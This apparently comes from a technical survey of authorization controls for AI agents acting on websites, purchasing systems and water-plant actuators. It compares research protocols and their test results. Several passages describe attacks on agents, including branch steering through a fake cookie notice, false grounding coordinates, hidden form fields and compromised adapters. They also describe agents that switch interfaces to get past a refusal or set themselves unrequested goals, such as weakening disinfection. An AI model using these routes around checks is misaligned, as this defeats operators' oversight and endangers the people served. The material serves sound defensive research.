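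For a website, the plant could check the HTTP request that a click produces. *ceLLMate* (2025) enforces policy on these requests because they carry out the operation regardless of what the button looked like. It relies on an "agent sitemap", a file that matches each kind of request to an action such as placing an order. Few sites publish anything equivalent, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Without a sitemap, the system in that paper can only restrict the agent to approved hosts. That would keep the plant's agent on the supplier's site but wouldn't distinguish asking for a quote from placing an order.

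### One effect, five routes

Translating the click doesn't help if the agent can get the same result without clicking. The plant's own purchasing system might accept an order through its window, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP server. If the decision point checks only orders placed through the window, an agent refused there can still place the order from the command line.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, address this problem, which their earlier certificates for data export didn't cover. The protocol has six steps:

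1. **Inventory.** The operator starts from each sink, such as the order database, and works backwards to list every route by which an agent could reach it.
2. **Coverage.** Software represents the routes as a graph and verifies that every path from an entry to its sink crosses the authorization check.
3. **Translation.** Each route has its own program, called a normalizer, that converts a request into a canonical effect. The effect has ten fields, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and the quantity. The normalizer must fill in any defaults.
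4. **Ticket.** If the policy allows the effect, the agent receives a ticket for that effect on one route. The ticket also fixes the user's permission, the version of the inventory, the current state of the affected record and the history of earlier effects.
5. **Commit.** Just before the effect, the system translates the request again and compares everything with the ticket. It uses up the ticket in the same indivisible step that produces the effect.
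6. **Receipt.** The system reports success only if the sink returns a matching receipt. If the effect may have happened but no valid receipt arrives, the outcome is unresolved, or "indeterminate" in the protocol's terms.

The coverage condition is simple to write down. For a route r, let u be its entry and d the point where its effect becomes durable. Let V(p) be the points along a path p, and C the set of points where the check runs. Then

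$$\forall r\ \ \forall p : u_r \rightsquigarrow d_r,\qquad V(p) \cap C \neq \varnothing$$

Every path on every listed route includes at least one checkpoint. The reference software tests this by deleting the checkpoints from the graph. If any entry can still reach its sink, some path bypasses the checkpoints, and the software rejects the inventory.

### Same policy, separate tickets

The policy evaluates only the canonical effect, regardless of the route the agent takes. If the purchasing system's API had looser rules than its window, an agent whose order was refused in the window could get it accepted through the API.

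A ticket, however, works on only one route. Suppose the agent gets a ticket through the window, where the box for a two-year service plan is empty. It then presents the ticket to the API, which adds the plan unless the agent declines it in the request. If the API accepted the ticket, the plant would pay for a plan that the original check didn't cover. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, this attempt permanently cancels the ticket, and the agent must apply for a new one through the API. Both tickets share an idempotency key based on the task and the request, so the agent can't place two orders by switching routes.

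The commit check should often catch the service plan anyway, because it translates the API request and finds a different effect. The route restriction is therefore partly a backup. It also leaves a clear entry in the log when an agent gets permission in one place and tries to use it in another.

The protocol has to carry an agent's history over from one route to another. If an agent reads a confidential document in an application window and then sends its contents to an outsider through MCP, the protocol treats the combination as a disclosure. The user's permission must cover that disclosure as well as the two separate actions.

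### Testing the sixty routes

Zhu and Wang built a reference system with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document, creating a support ticket and granting access. Each family has five interfaces, which gives 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios in each of two runtimes, one that called the authorization software directly and one that passed each request through a queue.

| Scenario | Cases per runtime | Result |
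|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | 480 | Committed |
| Forbidden action | 480 | Denied |
| Forbidden action moved to another interface | 384 | Denied |
| Ticket moved to another route | 96 | Committed after a new ticket |
| State changed before commit | 96 | Denied |
| Unregistered interface | 96 | Denied |
| Confidential read followed by an outside send | 100 | Send denied |

Across both runtimes, there were 960 commits, 2,312 denials and 192 commits after re-preparation, and every case ended as specified. Both runtimes used the same authorization software and scenarios, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

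Zhu and Wang also calculated what simpler controls would have decided, to see which parts of the protocol mattered. A guard on a single interface would have classified 576 of the 1,732 scenarios correctly. One policy for all interfaces would have classified 1,440 correctly and misclassified the ticket transfers, the state changes and the disclosures. The transfers count as errors only because the protocol forbids them, so this comparison can't measure how much harm that rule prevents.

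The mutation tests introduced deliberate faults:

- **Inventory and graph.** The verifier rejected all 24 faulty versions, which included missing routes and paths around the check.
- **Translation.** The normalizers rejected all 720 faulty requests. For each of the 60 routes, these covered the omission of each required field and two kinds of mislabelled action.
- **Commit.** All 168 probes ended as specified. The system stopped 132 before any effect, including those with stale state or an expired permission. Another 24 replayed a completed request without producing a duplicate, and 12 with a missing receipt ended as indeterminate.
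- **Logs.** A separate checking program rejected all 26 records that the researchers had corrupted, even when they had recalculated the digests to match.

### Routes nobody listed

The verifier could detect a deleted route because the reference system requires exactly one route for every combination of effect and interface. It cannot detect a route that nobody thought to require. If a software update adds a "reorder" link to the purchasing system's emails, the graph can pass every test while the agent orders gaskets through that link. Zhu and Wang explicitly assume that the inventory matches the real deployment exactly. When somebody finds a new route, the operator has to issue a new version of the inventory, which invalidates outstanding tickets.

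The reference system also doesn't determine what a click at given screen coordinates will do. It receives requests that are already structured, so a request from a graphical interface contains a registered submit handler and the form's contents. Something else has to establish that a click at coordinates (640, 410), for example, will trigger that handler. Free-form shell commands are out of scope too.

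Even on listed routes, the disclosure rule depends on labels, and it can't track text that an agent copies through the clipboard or a screenshot. No language model chose any of the actions in the tests, and the software and logs are private. Zhu and Wang wrote adapters for the request formats of two public agent systems, WeaveBench and Magentic-UI, but didn't run either system with the protocol installed.

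### Planning before looking

A ticket can authorize exactly the order an agent places, even if a malicious web page was used to manipulate the agent into placing it. Foerster and colleagues address that risk by adapting CaMeL to agents that work through a screen. The planner still writes the whole program in advance, but it now includes branches for what might appear on the screen, and a separate perception model supplies the coordinates.

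The planner has to anticipate a great deal, so its programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues tried the method on 109 ordinary desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. The protected agent completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The 57% figure is a poor guide for purchases, since a failed attempt may already have placed an order.

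An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Cross-checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped some but not all versions of this attack.

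Choudhary and colleagues attacked the grounding step of the same system. The program was supposed to upvote a forum post, but a fake moderator's notice on the page supplied false coordinates. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post. The program hadn't changed, so reviewing its code would not have revealed the attack.

Their own system, Secure-CUA, writes a short program for each action instead of one for the whole task. It first covers untrusted parts of the page with numbered masks, and the planning model works from the masked page. For the gasket order, the program could look like this:

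```python
total = query(7, "What is the order total in euros?", float)
if total <= 4000:
    emit(Click("the 'Place order' button"))
else:
    emit(Finish(answer="The total is over the limit"))
```

A separate model reads only region 7 and must return a number. Text in that region can affect which branch runs, but it can't change the button or add an action. The grounding model also works from the masked page, so an advertisement can't cause it to locate the button incorrectly. Just before the click, the software checks that the target is a permitted element and that the page hasn't changed since the program was written.

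Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, five times with each of three models. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for Foerster and colleagues' whole-program approach. The results varied by model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA did better than the unprotected agent on all four sites, but with Claude Opus 5 it scored up to 13.4 percentage points lower on a single site. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent.

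None of these runs included an attack. The case for Secure-CUA's security is a proof that assumes the masks cover everything an attacker controls and grounding is accurate. People wrote the masking rules by hand, and the shop's administration site alone needed 123. The proof doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. If text in region 7 tricks the reader into returning 900 when the total is 9,000, the program places the order.

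### The supplier's order form

The plant therefore needs another check when the agent is about to submit the form. This check should not treat the agent's description of its click or the button's label as evidence, because both may say "continue to the next page" when the click submits the form. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) builds the approval from the live form. The browser reads the destination, recipient and amount from the elements it is about to use. It displays them in its own frame, where the page can't alter them, and verifies them again when it carries out the action.

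The tests covered 24 scenarios and several models. Attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases without the card and in none with it. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A simulated user made the approval decisions, so the tests didn't measure how carefully real people would read the card.

For the gaskets, the browser could send the decision point this action:

```json
{
  "action": "purchase.submit",
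  "page_host": "shop.pumps.example",
  "submits_to": "shop.pumps.example/orders",
  "fields": {
    "item": "DP-200 gasket set",
    "quantity": "1",
    "total": "900.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "deliver_to": "Waterworks, Gate 2",
    "service_plan": "none"
  }
}
```

The request needs both web addresses because a form on the supplier's page can send its contents to another site. The decision point compares both with the plant's list of suppliers. It also checks the delivery address and reserves 900 of the 4,000 euros left after the pump payment.

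The fields must include everything the browser will send. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that hidden form fields don't appear in the accessibility tree, the page description that many agents read. A hidden field could therefore add the service plan without the agent seeing it. Iqbal's system, INTACT, also records which company's script created each element and asks the user before acting on one created by a third party's script. On 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could only trigger a request for consent.

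The live fields may contain only a basket number, with the price stored on the supplier's server. The page might display "900 euros", but that text doesn't control what the supplier charges. If the decision point can't get the total from a trusted source, such as a checkout signed by the supplier, it should refuse the click or refer it to the manager with the total marked as unverified. It should do the same if a script changes the fields between approval and submission.

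The plant's last chance to stop the order is just before its browser sends the request. A refusal at that point leaves the form filled in but unsent. But some sites transmit text as the user types, so any check on confidential information has to come before the agent starts filling in the form. A refusal must also cover orders through the supplier's API and by email, because the agent could otherwise use those to order the gaskets.

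An ordinary web form may accept the same order twice, so if the page freezes after the click, the agent must not click again. Instead, the agent can look for the order in the supplier's account history, or the manager can call the supplier. Only the supplier can cancel the order, on whatever terms it offers; the browser's Back button won't cancel it.

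## Industrial actuators

Refusing the gasket order or a wrong bank transfer leaves the money in the plant's account, but blocking an industrial command can be dangerous because the process keeps running. For example, a tank that is about to overflow will do so if a decision point refuses the command to stop its inlet pump.

An actuator is a device, such as a pump or a valve, that turns a command into a physical change. A controller is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators, often many times a second. A setpoint is the value the controller is set to maintain, such as 2.0 milligrams of chemical per litre. The plant's interlock blocks any setpoint outside the range of 1.0 to 2.5 milligrams per litre. A safety-instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit.

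Switching something off isn't always safe. If a water plant's dosing pump stops while the water keeps flowing, the plant may send untreated water to its customers. Engineers have to work out the safe state for each process in advance, and a general protocol can't do that for them.

Two families of international standards apply here. IEC 62443 covers protecting industrial control systems from attackers. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, meaning how dependably protective equipment works when needed, and has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Security and safety can conflict, because an access control that keeps attackers from issuing a shutdown command can also delay a legitimate shutdown.

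### What a command has to carry

*Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026) proposes a protocol for commands that agents send to operational technology (OT), the equipment that runs physical processes. IEC 62443 requires operators to identify who acts, control what they may do and keep records, but it doesn't define a message format for including proof of the agent's identity and authority in a command. Older control protocols such as Modbus accept commands largely based on where on the network they came from.

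The August 2026 draft attaches a Command Authority Envelope to each command. The envelope can contain five "bindings":

1. The agent's identity, which a signature confirms.
2. A reference to the principal, the person or organization on whose authority the agent acts.
3. A signed, revocable grant that names the agent, the asset and the operation, and has an expiry date.
4. A "binding moment", in which a named person signs this exact action, for example with one of Schrock's EMILIA receipts.
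5. An audit record, with a receipt proving that it is in an append-only log.

The enforcement point sits on a conduit, the IEC 62443 term for a path between two zones of a plant's network. It blocks a command if any required binding is missing, expired, revoked or impossible to verify. The requirements depend on the action's risk class.

| Class | Example | Required bindings |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading the chlorine level | Identity and audit record |
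| Adjust | Moving a setpoint within its interlocked range | Identity, principal, grant and audit record |
| State-change | Operating a breaker or leaving the interlocked range | All five |

Each plant uses its hazard analysis to assign its actions to these classes, and decides whether to apply the protocol to reads. The draft recommends a human signature for Adjust actions but doesn't require one.

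### Lowering the dose to 1.6

Suppose the chemical is chlorine and the agent wants to lower the setpoint from 2.0 to 1.6. Morrison and Whiteside leave the envelope's overall encoding to a later version, so this simplified example shows only what it might contain:

```json
{
  "agent": "dosing-agent.waterworks.example",
  "principal": "plant-manager",
  "grant": {
    "id": "sha256:51fd...",
    "asset": "dosing-line-1/setpoint",
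    "verb": "write",
    "expires": "2026-09-30T00:00:00Z"
  },
  "action": { "value": "1.6", "unit": "mg/L" },
  "human_approval": null,
  "audit_receipt": "sha256:c07b...",
  "nonce": "b41e...",
  "issued_at": "2026-09-14T11:05:00Z"
}
```

The change stays within the interlock's range, so the plant can class it as Adjust, and the manager doesn't have to sign it. The enforcement point verifies the agent's signature, the grant and the audit receipt. The timestamp and the single-use nonce limit how long anyone can replay the message. The command then goes to the controller, which applies the interlock and adjusts the pump.

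The grant has to name the asset and the operation but not the value. This agent's grant would therefore cover both 1.1 and 1.6, and only the interlock or a further policy would limit which value the agent could choose. A human signature would cover the exact value.

The envelope also can't show whether 1.6 is a good dose. *Chlorination as a critical control point*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, lists residual chlorine, flow rate, dose, turbidity, temperature and pH as characteristics to monitor. None of these is among the five bindings, so the plant's policy still has to check the sensor, the flow and the technician's work status just before the write.

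Commercial software already similarly separates routine changes from changes to the limits. *See It Work*, a product page from the vendor XMPro, describes agents that adjust water-treatment doses within an approved envelope. One agent checks each dose against permit margins and the health of the analyser. People control the envelope and the maximum dose.

A refusal leaves the dose at 2.0, and restoring the old setpoint after a bad change corrects only the water still to come.

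### When the reply gets lost

If the connection drops just after the enforcement point sends 1.6 to the controller, the outcome is unresolved, and the enforcement point must not report it as performed or refused. Morrison and Whiteside consider "refused" the worse mistake because it would lead operators to believe that nothing had reached the process. The enforcement point also must not settle the question by asking the agent.

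The agent can read the setpoint back from the controller, but a stored value of 1.6 doesn't prove that the pump slowed. A downstream chlorine analyser gives better evidence once the newly dosed water reaches it. Morrison and Whiteside recommend confirming the result over a channel independent of the command path when a corrupted command would be hazardous, especially for functions rated SIL 2 or above.

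A retry is a new action and needs a new envelope. Repeating "lower the dose by 0.4" could reduce the dose a second time, from 1.6 to 1.2. Repeating "set the dose to 1.6" gives the same setpoint, but even that could do harm if an operator had raised the dose in the meantime.

When a command needs a human signature, that signature works only once. The enforcement point has to record it as used in storage that survives a restart, or a power cut would make it usable again. It can't be reused even if the command's outcome is unresolved, so a person has to decide again before any retry. Two enforcement points with separate records could each accept the same signature, so the draft allows only one enforcement point per asset. A plant that wants a standby would have to make sure the standby takes over the record too.

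### A dose of 2.7

After a storm, the agent might propose a dose of 2.7, which is above the interlock's upper limit. This is a State-change, so the manager has to sign it. The signature gets the command past the enforcement point, but the interlock still blocks it. An engineer would first have to raise the limit, which is a separate action that has its own hazard review and that the agent shouldn't have permission to take.

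AADP checks limits before involving a person, so it would deny a dose of 2.7 outright. That seems better for a hard limit, since the manager's approval couldn't take effect. Morrison and Whiteside's approach suits a narrower operating range inside the hard limits. The plant could let the agent choose any dose from 1.4 to 2.2, require a signature for the rest of the interlocked range, and refuse everything beyond it.

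Regulators may also limit how far a dose can move. A guide from the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources lists a change in disinfectant dose of more than 0.5 parts per million (about 0.5 milligrams per litre in water) from the approved residual as a case for plan review. If the approved figure were 2.0, a dose of 1.6 would stay within the threshold and 2.7 would exceed it. Two successive cuts of 0.4 would also exceed it, although each is less than 0.5 and the result is still inside the interlocked range. The decision point must therefore compare the new dose with both the approved figure and the current setpoint.

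### Should a shutdown depend on trust?

Morrison and Whiteside's central rule is that their protocol "fails closed on authority, never on safety". If the enforcement point can't verify an agent's authority, it refuses the agent's command. But a failed check must not block or delay a safety-instrumented system, an emergency shutdown, a hardware interlock or a protective relay that acts on its own criteria. These protections must keep working even when every network is down.

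The rule conflicts with another draft, *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026), which applies the Agent Trust Transport Protocol. The protocol gives each agent a signed "passport" with a trust level from L0 to L4. A gateway verifies every message and compares the agent's level with the minimum for the command. Safety-critical commands need L4, which requires a key bound to hardware. In oil and gas plants, two gateways must also verify an emergency shutdown command. The first version, from March 2026, had the same gating, and the August revision kept it.

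The reason for these checks is that attackers also target safety equipment. Sharif cites the 2017 TRITON attack, in which attackers sent unsigned commands to a safety-instrumented system. In one of Sharif's examples, a compromised agent with an L1 passport tries to open a safety relief valve, and the gateway blocks the attempt. An attacker who could freely operate such valves or switch off protective equipment might cause the accident that the equipment is meant to prevent.

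The case against Sharif's rules is that passports expire, clocks drift and gateways break down, often without any attacker. The rules cover the inputs to safety functions as well as commands, so readings from gas detectors, for example, need at least L2. In Sharif's temperature-sensor example, the message broker drops any reading whose timestamp is more than 30 seconds off. If gas detectors went through the same check, a detector with a faulty clock could report a real leak, and the broker would drop the reading and raise an alert about an invalid message rather than about gas.

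Sharif provides for failures. A standby gateway must take over within 100 milliseconds, and safety-critical systems must have a hardware bypass that someone activates with a physical key. A person at the gateway can also issue a temporary L4 passport for up to 60 minutes. These measures would help with a slow problem, but they are little use if the process has to stop within seconds and nobody is at the gateway. Requiring two gateways for a shutdown also makes it more likely that a breakdown will block it. Sharif asks for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of failure a year for each gateway, or about ten minutes a year for a shutdown that needs both.

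Speed is another difficulty. The checks in Sharif's worked example take 1.87 milliseconds in total, which is fast enough for a dosing pump. But protective relays on the power grid must respond in less than a millisecond, so Sharif requires faster hardware and passports that the gateway has verified in advance. Under Morrison and Whiteside's rule, the relay wouldn't wait for a passport check at all.

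Morrison and Whiteside have the better argument about protective functions that act on their own measurements. Sharif's concern applies more strongly to commands that reprogram, bypass or disable those functions. The two positions are compatible, because under Morrison and Whiteside's draft an agent's command to put a safety system into bypass mode would be a State-change and would need a person's signature.

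Neither draft deals well with an agent that detects danger before the safety system does. Morrison and Whiteside list an emergency stop among the actions their protocol covers, so an agent's request to stop the process might have to wait for a signature. A plant could instead connect the agent's alarm to the safety system as an extra input that can trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. A hijacked agent could then stop the plant repeatedly, so this makes sense only where the hazard analysis shows that false shutdowns are tolerable.

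A high trust level is also weak evidence that a command is right. A hardware-bound key is hard to steal, but an agent compromised by prompt injection will sign the attacker's command with it. Sharif's draft limits the damage with value ranges, a cap on writes per minute and lists of permitted operations. For the change to 1.6, these limits would matter more than the passport level. The draft is also inconsistent about that level. It requires L4 for chlorine dosing but only L2 for writing a single Modbus register, which may be how the plant changes the dose.

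The two drafts also differ on when a command counts as done. In another of Sharif's examples, an agent lowers a burner's setpoint from 850 to 780 degrees, and the gateway reports "verified_and_executed" once the controller returns the new value. This confirms that the controller accepted 780 but not that the burner cooled. Under Morrison and Whiteside's rules, the record couldn't list the process as changed until someone or something had observed the change.

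A safety system doesn't remove the need for authorization. Das (2026), in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, also keeps shutdown logic out of the authorization path, but notes that most harmful writes never reach the level that would trip a safety system.

### AADP in a disconnected plant

Morrison and Whiteside assume that a plant may have to run for long periods without an outside connection, either by design or because someone has isolated it during an incident. AADP fits this setting badly because all the machines acting as its decision point must stay in agreement. If the connection between the office and the treatment works fails, a machine at the works can't detect whether someone in the office has since engaged the kill switch, so it must stop issuing decisions to comply with Saha's draft.

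Under AADP's fail_closed setting, all governed agent actions at the works then stop. Even fail_static would hold up the change to 1.6 if the policy attaches an obligation to confirm that no technician is working on the line.

The plant could avoid this by giving the works its own decision point and treating it as a separate domain. Dosing changes could then continue during an outage, but the office would lose its single kill switch, and the works would need one of its own. Morrison and Whiteside's design requires less agreement between machines, because each enforcement point only has to keep the record of spent signatures for its own assets. That suits an isolated plant, but it can't enforce a limit that several assets share, such as a daily cap on chlorine across three dosing lines.

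AADP's kill switch also has no exemption for safety functions, so it would block even an agent's shutdown command. Safety systems and the operators' local controls must therefore stay outside AADP.

### How old can a revocation list be?

When Morrison and Whiteside's enforcement point is offline, it verifies envelopes against stored copies of the agents' keys, the directory of approvers and a checkpoint of the audit log. It also needs a record of revoked grants. If any stored copy exceeds its maximum age, the enforcement point rejects agents' commands. Each new command needs its own receipt from the audit log, so a plant that expects long outages would have to run the log on site.

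The maximum age determines both how long an honest agent can keep working and how long a revoked one can. Let B be the maximum age, and suppose the connection fails just after an update. If the office revokes a grant r hours into the outage, the agent can go on using it for

$$B - r \quad \text{hours, for } 0 \le r \le B$$

If B is 24 hours and an outage starts at 08:00, an agent whose grant the office revokes at 10:00 could keep changing the dose for another 22 hours. If B is one hour, that agent would have stopped at 09:00, but so would every honest agent at the works. Morrison and Whiteside require each plant to declare its limits, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully resolved this trade-off.

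Sharif wants revocations to reach every gateway within a second. But when a section of the power grid loses its connection, its gateways must keep operating with their stored revocation lists, and the rule sets no maximum age for those lists. This lets honest agents keep working, but a compromised agent could also continue for as long as the outage lasts and its passport remains valid.

A plant could set a longer limit for small adjustments than for riskier commands. It should also let on-site operators cut off an agent directly, for example by unplugging its network connection, which doesn't require a list.

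### Replacing an unsafe command

Authorization can only allow or block a command, whereas runtime assurance can replace an unsafe command with a safe one. In the Simplex architecture, which Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) describe in a NASA paper, a monitor switches control to a trusted controller when an untrusted one violates a safety property. Engineers are starting to use this method to put AI and other unverified software into safety-critical applications such as aircraft operations, and NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidelines.

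If $u_{agent}$ is the agent's command and $u_{backup}$ is the trusted controller's, then the command that reaches the actuator is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{agent} & \text{if the monitor finds it safe} \\ u_{backup} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the water plant, the monitor could use the flow and the chlorine level to predict whether a dose of 1.6 would leave too little chlorine in the water. If so, a simple controller would take over and dose at 2.0. The monitor has to switch early enough, because chlorine added now won't help water that has already passed. In the original Simplex design, engineers must also prove that the backup controller is safe, which can be difficult. A later variant checks more during operation, so they don't have to verify the backup in advance.

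| | Authorization | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | May this agent issue this command? | Will the process stay safe? |
| Evidence | Signatures, grants and approvals | Sensor readings and a model of the process |
| If the check fails | The command doesn't go through | The backup controller takes over |
| Main gap | A dangerous command from an authorized agent | A harmful but "safe" command from an intruder |

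A plant needs both the authorization check and the monitor, and the backup controller must be able to act without a permit. Its command to dose at 2.0 has a different digest from the approved command to dose at 1.6, so a strict commit-time check would reject it. The monitor and the backup therefore belong between the enforcement point and the pump. The enforcement point must also be notified of the replacement, or the log will wrongly record that the plant dosed at 1.6. AADP has no outcome for a replaced command, so the closest report would be "failure", with the actual dose in the details.

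Government guidance identifies risks that call for both authorization and process monitoring. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from the US and six other countries warn that process models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. For example, a dosing model fitted to summer water might choose the wrong dose in winter. The agent's grant would still be valid, so only a check on the process itself could catch the mistake, provided that the monitor's own model hadn't drifted too. Preventing a bypass is more a task for authorization, because a monitor that has been switched off can't replace a bad command.

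### What exists in software

In August 2026, Morrison and Whiteside reported no interoperable implementation of the Command Authority Envelope, though some of its components have working software. Three versions of the EMILIA software, all by the same team, agree on 193 test cases, and an outside developer's version passes a subset of them. These tests cover grants and approvals, not commands to a real controller. Morrison and Whiteside are asking for an independent implementation that works with at least one industrial control protocol, and for a review by people experienced in operational technology and critical infrastructure.

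## Tasks that cross several domains

Each of the agent's six steps in the pump replacement has its own check, and all six can pass even when the job as a whole breaks the plant's rules. For instance, if the manager caps the repair at 6,500 euros, separate checks could still approve 6,000 for the pump and 900 for the gaskets.

Exceptions on an account can add up across steps, as money can. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of a policy that requires a more senior reviewer for any account with three or more material exceptions. Several components of the workflow each clear one exception, so the count that reaches the escalation rule is below three. Each component acts within its permitted scope, so a monitor that checks one step at a time detects no violation.

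In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on 80 scripted violations that built up over several steps, such as sending an approved auditor a file made from data the user had restricted. The monitor caught 69 with its record of earlier steps and 16 without it.

### When the next component changes the action

Even a single action passes through several components, and a fact checked by one can be lost before the action reaches the next. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a payment to a merchant identified by an alias. A policy gateway approves the payment, and an adapter then replaces the alias with a bank account number. If a compromised adapter inserts an attacker's account number, the adapter's signature is still valid and the payment tool is still on the approved list. A permit issued after this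 change would protect the attacker's account number from alteration.

CONTINUITY gives each component an assume-guarantee contract, an idea from the design of software built out of separate parts:

$$C_i = (A_i, G_i, P_i, M_i)$$

$A_i$ is what component i assumes about its input, and $G_i$ is what it guarantees about its output. $P_i$ lists the fields it must not change, and $M_i$ lists the changes it may make and the evidence each change needs. A guarantee counts only after a verifier has checked the component's work, and the guarantee must cover what the next component assumes. In the merchant example, the adapter may change the payee only if a trusted directory has signed a statement linking that alias to that account for this task.

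The goal is "end-to-end consequence integrity", which means that every effect has a verifiable chain of evidence behind it. Zheng and Yang prove that seven conditions are enough, even if an attacker controls the model:

1. The chain starts with a grant from a trusted issuer.
2. Earlier guarantees cover each component's assumptions.
3. Every security-relevant field stays the same or changes under a verified rule.
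4. No component adds authority, and outside data enters a protected field only if a trusted validator has released that exact value.
5. The permit and the sink refer to the same exact action.
6. The sink checks policy, revocation and reuse again just before the effect.
7. Every route to the effect passes through such a sink.

For the tests, Zheng and Yang modeled 32 kinds of fault in each of four domains: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. This gave 128 classes, with 20 variations of each.

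| Controls in place | Classes stopped, of 128 | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 0 | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 4 | 96.9% |
| Gateway that also checks provenance | 20 | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 24 | 81.3% |
| Policy gateway and exact permit | 44 | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 128 | 0% |

The gateway and exact permit together failed so often because nothing connected the action the gateway approved to the one the adapter produced. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for review.

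The 20 variations changed names, amounts and signatures but not the fault, so the percentages add nothing to the class counts. Zheng and Yang built the weaker configurations as simplified controls, and no language model took part. A deterministic test like this can show which check stops which fault. For example, removing the contract checks let 24 classes through again. The test can't show how often such faults occur, whether there are other kinds, or whether the trusted directory has the right account number.

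CONTINUITY also checks each effect separately, so the pump payment and the gasket order could together exceed the 6,500-euro cap even if each has a complete chain of evidence.

### Two refunds and one limit

Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, defines authority so that earlier actions count. What an agent may do at time t is the intersection of three sets:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = S \cap R_t \cap L$$

S is what the task requests, $R_t$ is what the runtime allows now, and L is what the original lease granted. Suppose an agent is about to pay a new supplier 6,000 euros. The request covers a payment of up to 6,500 euros and the lease allows up to 10,000, but the finance office has just limited payments to new suppliers to 5,000. The agent can't make the payment because the runtime no longer allows it.

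These sets contain sequences of actions, because a list of permitted single actions isn't enough. Two refunds can each meet a 100-dollar limit per refund and together break a 100-dollar limit on the total. After a history h of completed actions, the remaining authority is

$$\mathcal{B}_t[h] = (S/h) \cap (L/h) \cap R_t[h]$$

where S/h is whatever the request still permits after h. If several workers share a budget, h has to include what all of them have done. In 60 test runs, two workers each tried to refund 73 dollars from a shared 100. One refund went through every time, and the prototype refused the other.

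Most of Wang's paper is about saving work. If the underlying data haven't changed, Matoi can reuse an earlier analysis of what a workflow might do, but it always checks permission and budget again. Reuse saved only 3.49% of the total work in JavaScript and 1.79% in Python. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Wang could express only 5 of 16 user plans and 7 of 9 attack plans in Matoi's terms. Matoi completed the five legitimate transfers and refused the attack in all 35 pairings of an attack with a user's policy. The plans were scripted and the tools were simulated, so these results don't show how Matoi would handle an agent that improvises.

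The analysis must also cover everything that affects the outcome. In one constructed case, a hidden setting caused an unauthorized data export, and Matoi's model allowed the action because the setting wasn't on its list of inputs.

### Goals the agent sets itself

An agent on a long task invents intermediate goals. Suppose the failing pump can't sustain a dose of 2.0 and sets off an alarm. The agent makes clearing the alarm its goal and lowers the setpoint to 1.6, which the pump can sustain. The command is within the interlock's range and the alarm stops, but nobody asked the agent to weaken disinfection.

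Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, require authorization for the goal itself. The agent has to describe each new or changed goal in a structured form, including its possible actions, its resources and its test for success. A checker then applies this condition, among others:

$$K_{new} \subseteq K_{parent} \cap t^{-1}L$$

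$K_{new}$ contains every sequence of actions the new goal could lead to, and $K_{parent}$ contains those still available under its parent goal. L is what the original task permits, t is what the agent has already done, and $t^{-1}L$ is what remains permitted after t. If the plant's original task covers only buying a pump, clearing the alarm by changing the dose fails this test. The agent's written explanation of the goal doesn't affect the result.

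Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of cases, each with one legitimate plan and one that had drifted from the task. A fixed list of allowed actions let 33 of the 48 drifted plans reach a forbidden state. A stronger baseline that used the full history and the planned next steps prevented every forbidden state but still let 11 drifted plans finish. Five of those used extra resources, five relied on outdated permission, and one combined goals without the required evidence. The full mechanism stopped all 48 drifted plans and completed all 48 legitimate ones. Zhu and Wang constructed the cases, so these counts don't indicate how often real agents drift.

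Checking a goal change took a median of 84 microseconds. This delay is a less serious limitation than the mechanism's scope, which covers one person's authority over one task. The mechanism rejects any attempt to join goals from separate authorities, so the plant could use it for its own agent but not to approve a joint plan with the supplier's agent.

### Authority that shrinks during a task

The reasons for trusting an agent with a long task can also stop applying before the task ends. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA) distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. If the plant tested its dosing agent on clear water and a storm then muddies the river, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. ACCA then drops the claims that relied on those tests and recalculates the agent's authority. The agent might lose permission to change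 the dose but still be allowed to recommend a change. New tests on muddy water could restore its authority, up to a limit set by the responsible person.

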